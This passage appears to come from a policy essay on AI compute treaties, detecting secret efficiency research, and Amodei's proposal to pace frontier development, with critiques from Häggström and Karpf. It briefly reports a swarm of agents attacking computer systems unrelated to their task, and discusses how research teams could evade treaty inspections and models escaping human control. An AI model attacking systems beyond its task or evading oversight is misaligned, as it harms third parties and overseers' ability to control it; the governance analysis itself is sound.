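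The draft treaty would allow people to own unmonitored clusters of up to sixteen H100s. An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP uses only a tenth of the compute that requires approval, so it would be illegal only because of its purpose, which an inspector could not determine from the cluster's power use.

The best chance of catching the researchers comes when they try to use what they have found. Testing a method at full scale and training a powerful model with it both take many more chips than discovering it, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors could check the code for each large training run for methods that nobody knew before the treaty. A team that discovered the 3-fold method in a basement would then reveal it by trying to use it in a monitored data centre.

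This check fails if the team has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. It also does not stop the team from passing the method to a government outside the treaty. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and that even an honest government that will not open its military sites may be unable to prove it has no secret programme.

Automated research makes all of this harder. Today a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips. Other researchers may notice when well-known colleagues disappear, or may hear about the project from someone inside. Once AI systems can do the work, the project needs only chips and a copy of the right model. Copying a model takes little time, and small models can run on consumer hardware.

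Governments could respond by monitoring what people ask AI systems to do or letting chips run only approved models. They could also try to prevent the training of models that are good at AI research. Scher's example is a rule limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. None of these measures is reliable yet, partly because nobody knows how to prove that a model lacks an ability.

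If most research moved to AI systems on known chips, inspectors could watch it more closely than they could watch human scientists, because constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer moral and legal objections than constantly monitoring a person. But agents can already run many small experiments without much help, and open-weight models are available to anyone, so no treaty can now control some of the tools for secret research.

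### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Amodei proposes to limit how fast companies use new models to build better ones. Unlike the treaty, his plan does not ban whole areas of research or require anyone to keep a method secret.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and companies coordinate the pace of development, and that the United States seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

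*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines rules for a possible law. The rule most relevant to efficiency would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it.

Such a rule would slow the discovery of some efficiency gains, since companies use their models to make training cheaper as well as to design more capable successors. It would also be easier to defend in an American court than a ban on publishing, because it limits what a company does with its own model and leaves its researchers free to publish.

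Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on the essay, explains that the company can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model until at least January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. While that pause lasts, outsiders cannot buy access to the new models and distil them.

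Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if Anthropic's models were six generations away from escaping human control, the waits would add only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, Amodei's proposed legal wait of 90 days would add about a year and a half. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

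Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the American labs are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if Chinese companies did not also wait.

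Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the AI industry should not regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. A common speed limit could help whoever is ahead when it begins. Amodei's answer is to let outsiders check whether companies comply. Parekh describes a proposal for mandatory tests by the government or licensed third parties, who could block a model's release or even its training. Without such access, outsiders could not tell whether the company was keeping a new model away from its own research.

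The plan also gives a cautious company a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Bostrom argued that a developer can pause without losing its lead only if its rivals are far enough behind. If it publishes a method that cuts training compute 3-fold, its rivals can catch up sooner and it can't pause for as long. It can still publish its safety techniques, which Amodei wants other companies to adopt.
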